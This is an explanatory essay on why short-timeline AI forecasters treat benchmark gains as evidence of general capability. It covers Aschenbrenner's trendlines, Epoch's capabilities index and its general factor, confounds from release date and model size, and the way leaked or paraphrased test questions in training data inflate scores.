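# Why short-timeline forecasters treat benchmark progress as evidence of general capability

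## What do short-timeline forecasters infer from benchmark scores?

Short-timeline forecasters are people whose central forecast is that AI will be able to automate AI research, or most cognitive work, by about the early 2030s. Much of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark might consist of a few thousand exam questions with an answer key, or several hundred faulty programs with tests that show whether a repair works. Benchmark scores have risen quickly for years. The forecasters infer that AI systems are gaining general ability, meaning ability that extends well beyond the benchmark tasks. Their critics dispute this inference far more often than the scores themselves.

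### Tests and training

MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark built in 2020 from school and college exam material, measures how often a model picks the right option. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions and scores only the model's final answer. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench run the model's code to check whether it fixes a software fault.

A benchmark score depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives two examples in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of SWE-bench unaided, but 14 to 23 per cent inside Devin, a product that served as its harness (the software around a model in a test) and gave it tools and a way to work through a task in stages. Aschenbrenner also reports that Claude 3 Opus got about 60 per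 cent on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and he notes in a footnote that the model tried each question 32 times and the majority answer counted.

Percentage scores are also an imprecise measure of ability. A score of zero seldom means complete inability and a perfect score does not mean mastery, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent is a poor guide to how much more able the second system is. Benchmarks now quickly reach saturation, the point at which leading systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. According to Aschenbrenner, the best models answered about 5 per cent of MATH correctly when it was released in 2021, 50 per cent by the middle of 2022 and over 90 per cent by 2024. In August 2021, professional forecasters had predicted the mid-2022 score, and the result was above the top of their range.

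Interpreting such a rise requires a rough idea of how the models learn. Developers first train a model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Training on trillions of words produces a system with wide knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions, so developers then tune it on examples and on human judgements of its replies.

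Developers further train recent models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, often many times, and an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of program tests, marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Aschenbrenner pointed to a precedent in AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that first imitated human experts and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. In 2024 he called an equivalent second stage for language models a key research problem. RLVR is the closest equivalent that developers have since widely adopted.

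Both stages of training affect how far one can trust a score. Text prediction draws on much of the internet, where benchmark questions and answers circulate, so researchers value held-out tests, whose questions stayed out of training because the test writers kept them secret or wrote them later. RLVR works best on tasks that a machine can mark, which also make convenient benchmarks, so training and testing favour the same sort of problem even when no question has leaked.

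### From a score to a forecast

Suppose a new model gets 90 per cent on MATH. Getting from there to a forecast about the automation of research takes four steps.

1. The model earned the score. It did not reproduce answers that it had met in training.
2. The score reflects skill at that kind of task. The model could solve competition problems that are not in the set.
3. The skill extends to tasks nobody tested. Whatever makes the model good at competition problems also helps it to debug a program or plan an experiment, or the training that improved the one improved the others as well.
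4. The trend lasts long enough to matter. Later models go on improving until they can do the work that the forecast concerns.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A model might solve thousands of fresh competition problems, and so have real mathematical skill, yet be useless at choosing which experiment to run. Because the probabilities multiply, someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, conditional on the earlier ones, should put the chance of all of them holding at about 41 per cent. This calculation is a simplification, since skill can extend to some untested tasks and not others, but it explains how two people who look at the same chart and differ modestly at each step can end up far apart on dates.

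Most of the dispute is about whether benchmark scores indicate how well a model will do on untested tasks. Scores on unrelated tests tend to rise together, which is some evidence that they do. This pattern also allows Epoch AI, a research organisation, to combine a model's results on dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. One objection is jaggedness, or uneven ability, meaning that the same system performs like an expert on some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Another is the evaluation gap, the difference between how well a system scores on tests and how well it does in real use.

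### "Trust the trendlines"

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay is the boldest well-known version of the inference. It claimed that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He wrote that the people who had foreseen recent progress had simply trusted the trendlines.

He counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing, added about another half. Together these increased what he called effective compute roughly tenfold a year. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was a total increase of five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", meaning fixes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it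 tools or room to reason before answering.

Aschenbrenner translated computing power into ability by comparing models to students of different ages. He likened GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschooler, GPT-3 in 2020 to an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size should then lead to something like an expert with a doctorate. The comparison rests on benchmarks. GPT-4 outscored the vast majority of high-school students on their own exams, and in a footnote he argued that benchmark performance, given the right measure, improves with scale as smoothly as text prediction does. His example was GPT-4's results on coding problems, which followed a consistent trend over a millionfold range of training compute.

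He called the comparison with children "difficult and flawed", and the flaw makes a model's exam results weaker evidence of general ability than a pupil's. Pupils are alike in so many other ways that one who passes calculus can almost certainly also remember yesterday's lesson, notice when a plan has gone wrong and learn a new job in a few months. A model that passes calculus after training on much of the internet may not be able to do these things.

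Situational Awareness argues mainly that the trend will persist and covers the other steps briefly. On leaks, a footnote asserts that the exams were not in the training data, since AI companies need accurate measurements for their own research. It cites a Scale AI analysis that cleared the leading developers, but not all of the smaller ones, of overfitting to benchmarks. On untested tasks, Aschenbrenner admitted that GPT-4 was "somewhat uneven" but attributed most of the unevenness to hobbling, arguing that the raw intelligence was mostly there.

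If every failure counts as hobbling, no failure can count as evidence against a model's intelligence. The explanation becomes testable if its proponents name a fix in advance, and Aschenbrenner named several, including letting models use far more computation to think through a problem before they answer. He also acknowledged that progress might stall if developers ran out of training data. He expected models to saturate current benchmarks, but thought this mostly showed how difficult it is to write hard enough ones.

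Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*, counted eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed by May 2026, including the saturation of GPQA and the importance of the computation models use when answering. He counted another eight, about politics and the economy, as falsified. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post from June, rated the growth of effective compute and the claim that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 as on track. It left the 2027 claim open because nobody had yet demonstrated autonomous research from start to finish. The scorecard deserves some caution because its author disclosed that an AI system did much of the research and drafting.

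The evidence behind the grades is a larger problem. For the college-graduate claim, the scorecard cites GPT-5.4's score of about 83 per cent on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge-work tasks, Claude Fable 5's score of about 80 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and companies' use of AI agents in production. Most of this evidence shows that scores kept rising, which supports the claim that the trend has persisted. It cannot independently confirm that high scores carry over to untested work, because the grader has used scores to measure that work. The author seems aware of this. The grade will change to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, leading models still cannot complete most representative entry-level knowledge tasks without a person cleaning up afterwards. The post explicitly separates this bar from the benchmark bar.

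### When the tests get better

Some forecasters make a more cautious argument than the school ladder. They think much of the disagreement about timelines is about how to regard benchmarks, and they concede that nobody knows how wide the gap is between tests and applications. A sceptic who thinks existing benchmarks measure the wrong thing can describe a better one, perhaps with longer tasks, real codebases, and human judges where no automatic check will do. Other people have already built many such tests, including tests of the skills that go into AI research, and systems have made progress on most of them. Someone who still wants to ignore the scores has to believe that each new test has also failed to measure what matters.

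This is a good argument against the view that benchmark gains carry almost no information about progress towards transformative AI, but it is less clear how much more it shows. People can only build tests of things they know how to score, and developers can optimise for whatever can be scored. The untested tasks are therefore disproportionately ones that are hard to measure, such as deciding which problem is worth solving, and progress on them is probably slower than the average benchmark suggests. New tests may also focus on tasks that current systems can nearly do, and few of them last long enough to require a system to learn a deep new skill during the test, as an employee does over the first months in a job.

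The argument indicates the direction of progress but leaves its speed and breadth uncertain. Forecasters who make it tend to acknowledge this uncertainty and accept that big pieces may be missing.

### Discounting the scores

Many short-timeline forecasters discount benchmark scores before using them, and some do so explicitly. A common caricature is that they extend a line on a chart of test scores until it reaches 100 per cent and take that year as their forecast. Aschenbrenner invites this caricature with his rhetoric about straight lines.

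*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the clearest case of inference from benchmark scores. Its supporting *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems complete. The other, "benchmarks-and-gaps", estimates when systems will saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, and then adds the time needed to get from there to a system that can handle real work. Arguments of this kind typically allow for longer projects, poorer feedback, large codebases, cost and speed, and gaps that nobody has thought of.

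The method estimates how long skill on RE-Bench will take to carry over to real engineering, rather than assuming it carries over immediately, so the dispute is about that estimate. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a critique by other forecasters, roughly accepts the date for saturation but contends that a system which saturates RE-Bench might still be very far from a superhuman coder in production. *Comments on AI 2027* makes a sharper objection, that people have poor intuitions about what a job requires, so new gaps appear once systems cross the listed ones. A reply in the same discussion is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, though the person replying grants that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The chess example is some reason to think the objection is right, and if it is, forecasters should allow more for unknown gaps than feels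 natural.

Discounting can also push a forecast later even when the trend is rising. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* considered a fast trend in task length, but gave more weight to the fact that the unusually rapid progress its author had thought quite plausible for that year had not happened. The author now expected that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the trend, and doubted that existing benchmarks could measure tasks much longer than eight hours.

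Forecasters have also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by an employee of METR, an organisation that measures AI systems on long tasks, describes the writer's own month-old forecasts for software engineering as "much too conservative". *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which criticised arguments from straight lines on graphs, now carries a note from 2026 that reads "It looks like I was wrong!" By contrast, progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same authors, compares those predictions with events and puts the actual pace at about 70 to 90 per cent of the one forecast.

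## Why do scores on unrelated tests rise together?

A model that does well on mathematics benchmarks usually does well on coding and science benchmarks too. Several different causes could produce this pattern, and not all of them would improve performance on untested tasks.

Epoch AI measured how closely scores on different benchmarks rise together, using 15 benchmarks chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. It used rank correlation, which compares the order of the same models on two benchmarks. A value of 1 means the orders match exactly, and a value near 0 means one order doesn't help predict the other. The median over all pairs was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories had a median of 0.68. That gap is surprisingly small. If mathematics and coding had little to do with each other,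 we would expect scores on one mathematics test to predict scores on another much better than they predict scores on a coding test.

### Finding a general factor

Researchers often use principal component analysis to study how many separate things a set of benchmarks measures, which pairwise correlations don't show. The analysis treats each model as a point on a plot with one axis for each benchmark. Two benchmarks give a cloud of points on a sheet of paper, and twenty give a cloud in twenty dimensions. In either case, the analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. This direction, the first principal component, is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on until no variation remains.

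The first component's share of the variance indicates how well a single dimension can summarize the whole table of scores. With ten unrelated benchmarks and plenty of models, each component would account for about a tenth of the variance. When all of a component's weights are positive, models further along it tend to score higher on every benchmark, and researchers call such a component a general factor if it is large. A mix of positive and negative weights indicates a trade-off, in which models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do badly on others.

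Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports such an analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The largest weights were similar, at 0.30 for GPQA (doctoral-level science), 0.29 for a coding benchmark and 0.28 for competition mathematics problems. A second component was borderline statistically significant, and the rest looked like noise. Since most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, the analyst filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look more regular than a complete table would, because an estimate based on similar models is unlikely to deviate from the pattern.

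*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger factor in a larger set of models. It applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks model performance. Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis but covers only the variation the benchmarks share. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. In batteries of human cognitive tests, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

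Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, so adding another of the same kind provides little new information. The 75 per cent figure is also consistent with language models having a more unified intelligence than people do. A general factor describes a set of models on a set of tests, and it can be large because the models are general or because the tests are alike.

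### Turning the factor into an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a general factor from the start. Each model gets one number for its ability, and each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another for its slope. A model's expected score is then

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that a benchmark has a slope of 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A model 2 units above should score 88 per cent, and a model 1 unit below should score 27 per cent. Working backwards, scores of 88 and 27 per cent on this benchmark put two models 3 units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart, because a steeper benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly trivial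 over a narrower range of ability.

The formula lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method as stitching benchmarks together. An old model may have scores only on tests that are now saturated, while a new one has scores only on tests too hard for the old one. If enough models in between have taken both kinds, a computer can estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores, which puts the old and new models on one scale. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number oversimplifies ability.

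The index now draws on Epoch AI's data for 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a value of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a value of 150. Epoch fits all the data jointly, so a model's value can shift slightly when results for other models are added.

Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, scored about 137. Two years later, in September 2026, Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* listed that OpenAI model at 167, the highest score up to then.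 The record may have risen since, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that a successor outscores GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks.

The index is built on the assumption that models have a general ability, so it can't establish that they do. Still, if benchmarks were unrelated, a model's index value would predict its individual scores poorly, and Epoch finds that it predicts them well.

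The ranking of the models is better supported than the apparent speed of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, points out that the size of each gap depends on the use of a logistic curve. On that curve, the step from 27 to 50 per cent counts as 1 unit and the step from 50 to 88 per cent counts as 2, but other curves fit benchmark data about as well. A different curve would change the gaps but leave the order of the models and the broad trend much the same.

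The essay's greater concern is that the tests change along with the models, because designers build benchmarks to separate current models from those expected soon. The formula can distinguish improvements in models from changes in tests only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve, shifted and stretched, and real benchmarks follow it only roughly. An apparent acceleration could therefore come partly from a change in how people build benchmarks. Growth in the task lengths METR measures also sped up in 2024, but those measurements are one of the 59 inputs to the index and may share the same distortion, so they only partly confirm the acceleration.

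### One ability or many investments

Epoch's post on Claudiness offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. They do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

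Some AI systems have been narrow and others more general. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict web text, yet they soon beat specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look almost the same whether a general capability raised them all or developers worked on each subject separately. In either case, this year's model would beat last year's on mathematics, coding and science, and a developer with a large budget would beat one with a small budget on all three. Principal component analysis would find a large first component with positive weights in both cases, because it uses only the scores and not how much separate work went into each.

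In the deep world, a model with a high index value should also be good at tasks that nobody has trained for, whereas in the contingent world it should be good only at what some developer has paid to improve. Broad progress in the contingent world therefore lasts only as long as developers can afford to work on everything at once.

This matters less for some short-timeline forecasts than for others. AI research could be automated even in a contingent world, at least for the parts of the job that AI companies know how to train models to do, because the companies have strong reasons to invest in it. Automating most cognitive work would require either wide generalisation or an enormous number of separate investments.

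Epoch's second component is a hint about which world is closer to the truth. It has positive weights on benchmarks for computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on video understanding and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The analyst's colleague looked at it and said "it's Claude". It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

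Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, programming in which the model plans and carries out many steps by itself. Its models became excellent at this without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics, which should not happen in a strictly deep world. The post treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and says developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

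The second component is at right angles to the first by construction, so it can only show a model's relative strengths. If Anthropic's work on coding also raised Claude's scores on everything else, that benefit would appear in the first component, indistinguishable from other general progress. Claudiness shows that the benefits of focused training are uneven, but it is little help in estimating the size of the shared benefit. Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in another are better suited to that.

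Psychologists have argued about a similar ambiguity for more than a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) connects the two debates. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small abilities, and that different tests share some of them. Scores would then correlate even though no single ability underlies them all.

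Thomson's account suggests a plausible middle position for AI. Solving a physics problem and repairing a program both require a model to follow detailed instructions, keep track of intermediate results and notice contradictions. Training that improves any of these skills would raise both scores. How much the gains carry over to an untested task would depend on how many of its required skills the tested tasks also use. The tested tasks might use most of the skills needed to plan a short experiment, but not most of those needed to run a laboratory for a year.

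### Models of different ages

Scores can also rise together because newer models are better. Suppose that two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both by 10 points a year. Each model's score on each skill deviates from the trend by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

In a sample of models released evenly over four years, both trends rise by 40 points. A quantity spread evenly over a range of 40 has a variance of 40²/12, or about 133, and the random deviations add a variance of 25 to each skill. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total, 133/158, or about 0.84. For models released within a single year, the trend contributes a variance of only 10²/12, or about 8, so the correlation falls to 8/33, or about 0.25, although the skills are as unrelated as before.

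This confound can produce a large general factor. If five unrelated skills of this kind were measured on models from four years, the first component would account for about 87 per cent of the variance.

Epoch warns about the same effect in its own correlations. METR's task-length results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

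Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date, using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GPQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Before the adjustment, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, hardly more than in the toy example, where the skills are unrelated. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the analysis on how much better or worse each model did than its date would predict. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. In the toy example, the same procedure would bring the correlations down to about zero.

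Release dates therefore explain some of the general factor but probably not most of it. However, progress did not follow a straight line, so if scores on all five benchmarks jumped at about the same time, subtracting a line would leave part of the jump in the data and create a spurious correlation. The sample of nineteen models is also small.

Another approach is to compare only models of similar age. Krakauer did this with four of the benchmarks, leaving out GPQA.

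| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer takes the decline after early 2024 as a sign that models began to specialise once developers introduced reasoning models. The last row has only four models, which is too few to support this. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and it usually accounts for much more. The leading models were also close to the ceiling on several of these benchmarks by then, so there was little real difference between their scores to correlate.

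The row for March 2023 to March 2024 is more informative. If these tests measured four unrelated skills, as in the toy example, the first component would account for about 44 per cent of the variance among models from one year. It actually accounted for 92 per cent. Something other than release date made models that did well on one of these tests do well on the others.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation underneath the general factor. Once the first component was removed from the five-benchmark data, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the mean of all 10 was −0.24. Most of this is a result of arithmetic, so it isn't strong evidence of trade-offs. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, the scores left after removing it add up to about zero for every model, and this alone forces the mean correlation to about −0.25.

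MATH and GPQA were an exception and remained positively correlated, as did GSM8K and HumanEval. When Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, these pairs had correlations of 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA. Difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work seem to be partly separate skills, even though both correlate with the general factor.

### Size and separate skills

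Models of the same age can differ greatly in size. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4 both came out between March 2023 and March 2024, and GPT-4 was far more expensive. If a larger model is better at everything, a sample that mixes large and small models will show a general factor regardless of their release dates.

Kearns (2025) investigates this directly in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A mathematics benchmark has low construct validity if, for example, its scores mostly reflect leaked answers or skill at guessing what the questioner wants. The same standard applies to a factor researchers extract from many benchmarks. If they call it "general capability", it should measure capability and not something else that varies between models.

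In a thesis using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download and run, Kearns found that the dominant factor looked like a proxy for model size. Kearns proposed a statistical model that represents size and ability separately. In it, size affects a language model's abilities, and those abilities determine its scores, apart from measurement error. When size was represented separately, the dominant factor disappeared and more specific abilities remained. The statistical model described the data better than an ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on tasks it had not been fitted to more accurately than a rival method, which extracts abilities from benchmark scores with principal component analysis and then relates them to size.

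The result does only limited damage to the short-timeline case. If making a model larger improves every measured skill, developers get broad gains from a single kind of spending, as forecasters who trust scaling expect. But a factor that tracks size reflects an input to the model, and a list of benchmarks that improve with it cannot show whether a new task will improve too. Developers also now spend heavily on reinforcement learning with chosen tasks, so size probably predicts a recent model's abilities less well than it did for the models on the leaderboard.

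Skills that all improve with scale can still improve at very different rates. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of open models on 12 benchmarks from the same leaderboard. It treated each family of models as having separate skills, such as mathematics and instruction following, and let each skill respond differently to model size and training data. This approach described the results better than a single scaling law for all benchmarks.

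The finding is compatible with a large general factor, because the correlation between two scores doesn't depend on how fast each one rises. Suppose every tenfold increase in training adds 20 points to a mathematics score and 5 points to a score for following instructions. The two scores are perfectly correlated, but someone who used the average gain of 12.5 points to forecast instruction following would expect it to improve two and a half times as fast as it does. An index can rise steadily while the skill a particular job depends on improves much more slowly. Both leaderboard studies leave out the leading commercial models, whose developers seldom disclose how large the models are, so the rates at the frontier could be quite different.

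### Abilities that the factor cannot show

The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed a competing way to evaluate models, raise a more basic problem with factor analysis. It works on differences between test-takers, so an ability that all current models have, or that all of them lack, never shows up as a factor. This causes little trouble with people, whose mental abilities have much the same structure from one generation to the next, but AI models change completely within a few years.

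The objection is serious for forecasters because many of them think current systems may lack something important. Suppose no model can learn a job over several months as a new employee does. The general factor would be just as large as it is now, and the index would keep rising as models improved in other ways. Neither would show that the ability was missing or whether models were close to gaining it. Similarly, if every model fails at something a child can do, the benchmark counts as difficult in the index, and only adding human test-takers would show that the failure is odd.

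The ADeLe researchers also argue that the samples of tests are too narrow. One earlier study found three factors in language models, another found one, and Epoch found two. The researchers attribute the disagreement to changing sets of models and limited sets of benchmarks. They describe Epoch's analysis as relying mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, which is slightly unfair because it also included coding, games and computer use. Epoch's index has since added creative writing and samples of professional work, but every version leaves out work that people can't easily score.

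Their alternative starts from a list of 18 capabilities, including attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. They rate how much of each capability a question requires, build a profile of what each model can handle, and compare the two to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They tested this on 15 models, using types of task they had left out when fitting the method. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests that a detailed profile carries over to unfamiliar tasks fairly well. The researchers are promoting their own method, but their point about shared and missing abilities holds even if a better method exists.

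Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. A strong correlation would favour the deep world. Epoch acknowledges that this is hard to do well. Outsiders don't know what a model has seen in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. People also pay more attention to a new benchmark when the best models do badly on it, so the well-known examples are a biased sample.

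Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test, though for a different purpose. They adapted three psychological tests for language models: a set of abstract pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The ten models they tested were all from 2025, so release dates can explain little of the result. Models' overall scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, but even 0.5 would mean that standard benchmarks help predict performance on very different tasks. The pattern puzzles were an exception. Scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average.

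## Can leaked test questions explain the gains?

Leaked questions can raise a score without any gain in ability. They can also make scores on unrelated tests rise together, because training data that includes one public benchmark probably includes others. Leaks clearly inflate some scores, but it is much less clear that they explain why scores have risen so much over several years.

### How questions get past the filters

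Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, usually happens without anyone cheating. Researchers publish a benchmark so that others can use it, and people copy its questions into code repositories, papers and tutorials. Developers who train on much of the internet collect these copies too. Some benchmarks are made from material that was already public. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark as 500 Python problems scraped from GitHub, mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. Developers train on the same projects because they are good examples of code.

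Even a weak model can score well on a test if it has been trained on the test data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored well on parts of a public leaderboard after training on benchmark data, even though they had no meaningful general ability.

Developers therefore try to filter test questions out of their training data. A typical filter discards any training document that shares a run of, say, 13 consecutive words with a test question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared the procedures that developers disclosed for nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All nine matched wording in some way, and the runs ranged from 10 to 20 words. Only the Gemini 2.5 report also mentioned filtering by meaning, and it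 gave no details.

Paraphrased questions easily pass filters that look for matching runs of words. One question in MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python exercises, reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." A 13-word filter could not catch even an exact copy of that sentence, which has only ten words. The training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains the same exercise in different words, with a different solution. A filter that matched shorter runs would catch more copies, but it would also discard a lot of harmless text that includes "write a function to".

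### Searching for duplicates in meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues call it soft contamination when training data contains items that match test questions in meaning but not in wording. They studied Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched a 1 per cent sample of the text from the first stage of training and all of the data used for later tuning, about 260 gigabytes in total.

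They first used a language model to convert each passage and test question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers. For each question, they took candidate training items from the passages with the closest numbers. An AI judge then decided whether learning to solve each one would be enough to solve the test question.

By this standard, every MBPP problem and 76 per cent of problems from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site, had at least one duplicate in the training data. None of the published filters tested would have removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicate pairs.

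False matches may have inflated the 76 per cent figure. The judge considered up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets, and a problem counted as contaminated if the judge accepted even one as a duplicate. If it wrongly accepted 0.3 per cent of candidates, and its errors were independent, about three-quarters of problems would be wrongly counted as contaminated. In a check against human labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates, although a second, stronger judge then rechecked the accepted pairs. Counting only the closest match gives more conservative estimates of 28 per cent for CodeForces and 90 per cent for MBPP. But this misses duplicates further down the list, so the true figure for CodeForces could be well above 28 per cent.

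It is also debatable how many of these duplicates are leaks. Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs were restatements or paraphrases in the same language. In 63 per cent, the two problems had different statements but the same underlying algorithm. In one such pair from MBPP, the test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string, while the training problem asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list. A programmer can solve the first with the method for the second by counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but has to notice this. Recognising that a known method solves a new problem is a large part of skill in competitive programming, so a model that learned methods from examples has learned something useful.

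*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* also reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. An earlier version of the paper gave the figure as 70 per cent, but the current version makes clear that this applies to the larger puzzles, of four rows by four columns or more. The Olmo team has since corrected its error. It had filtered its data and reported its ZebraLogic scores in good faith, so other developers could easily make the same mistake, and outsiders cannot check most developers' training data.

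### Practising on half of a benchmark

Finding duplicates does not show how much they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on both. Some copies were exact, and others were new versions that kept the logic of the original, such as a murder mystery with the same clues in a different story. For each benchmark, they also chose a related one that the training did not cover.

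| Training data | Change on practised half (points) | Change on unseen half (points) | Change on related benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, reworked copies | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworked copies | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
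| MBPP, reworked copies | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The most striking result is on MuSR's murder mysteries, where Olmo 3 rose from 66 per cent to about 87 per cent. It gained almost as much on mysteries it had never seen, which it cannot have done by remembering answers. A program generated all the mysteries from the same kind of plan, with two suspects and clues about means, motive and opportunity, so a model that learns to work through some of them can work through the rest.

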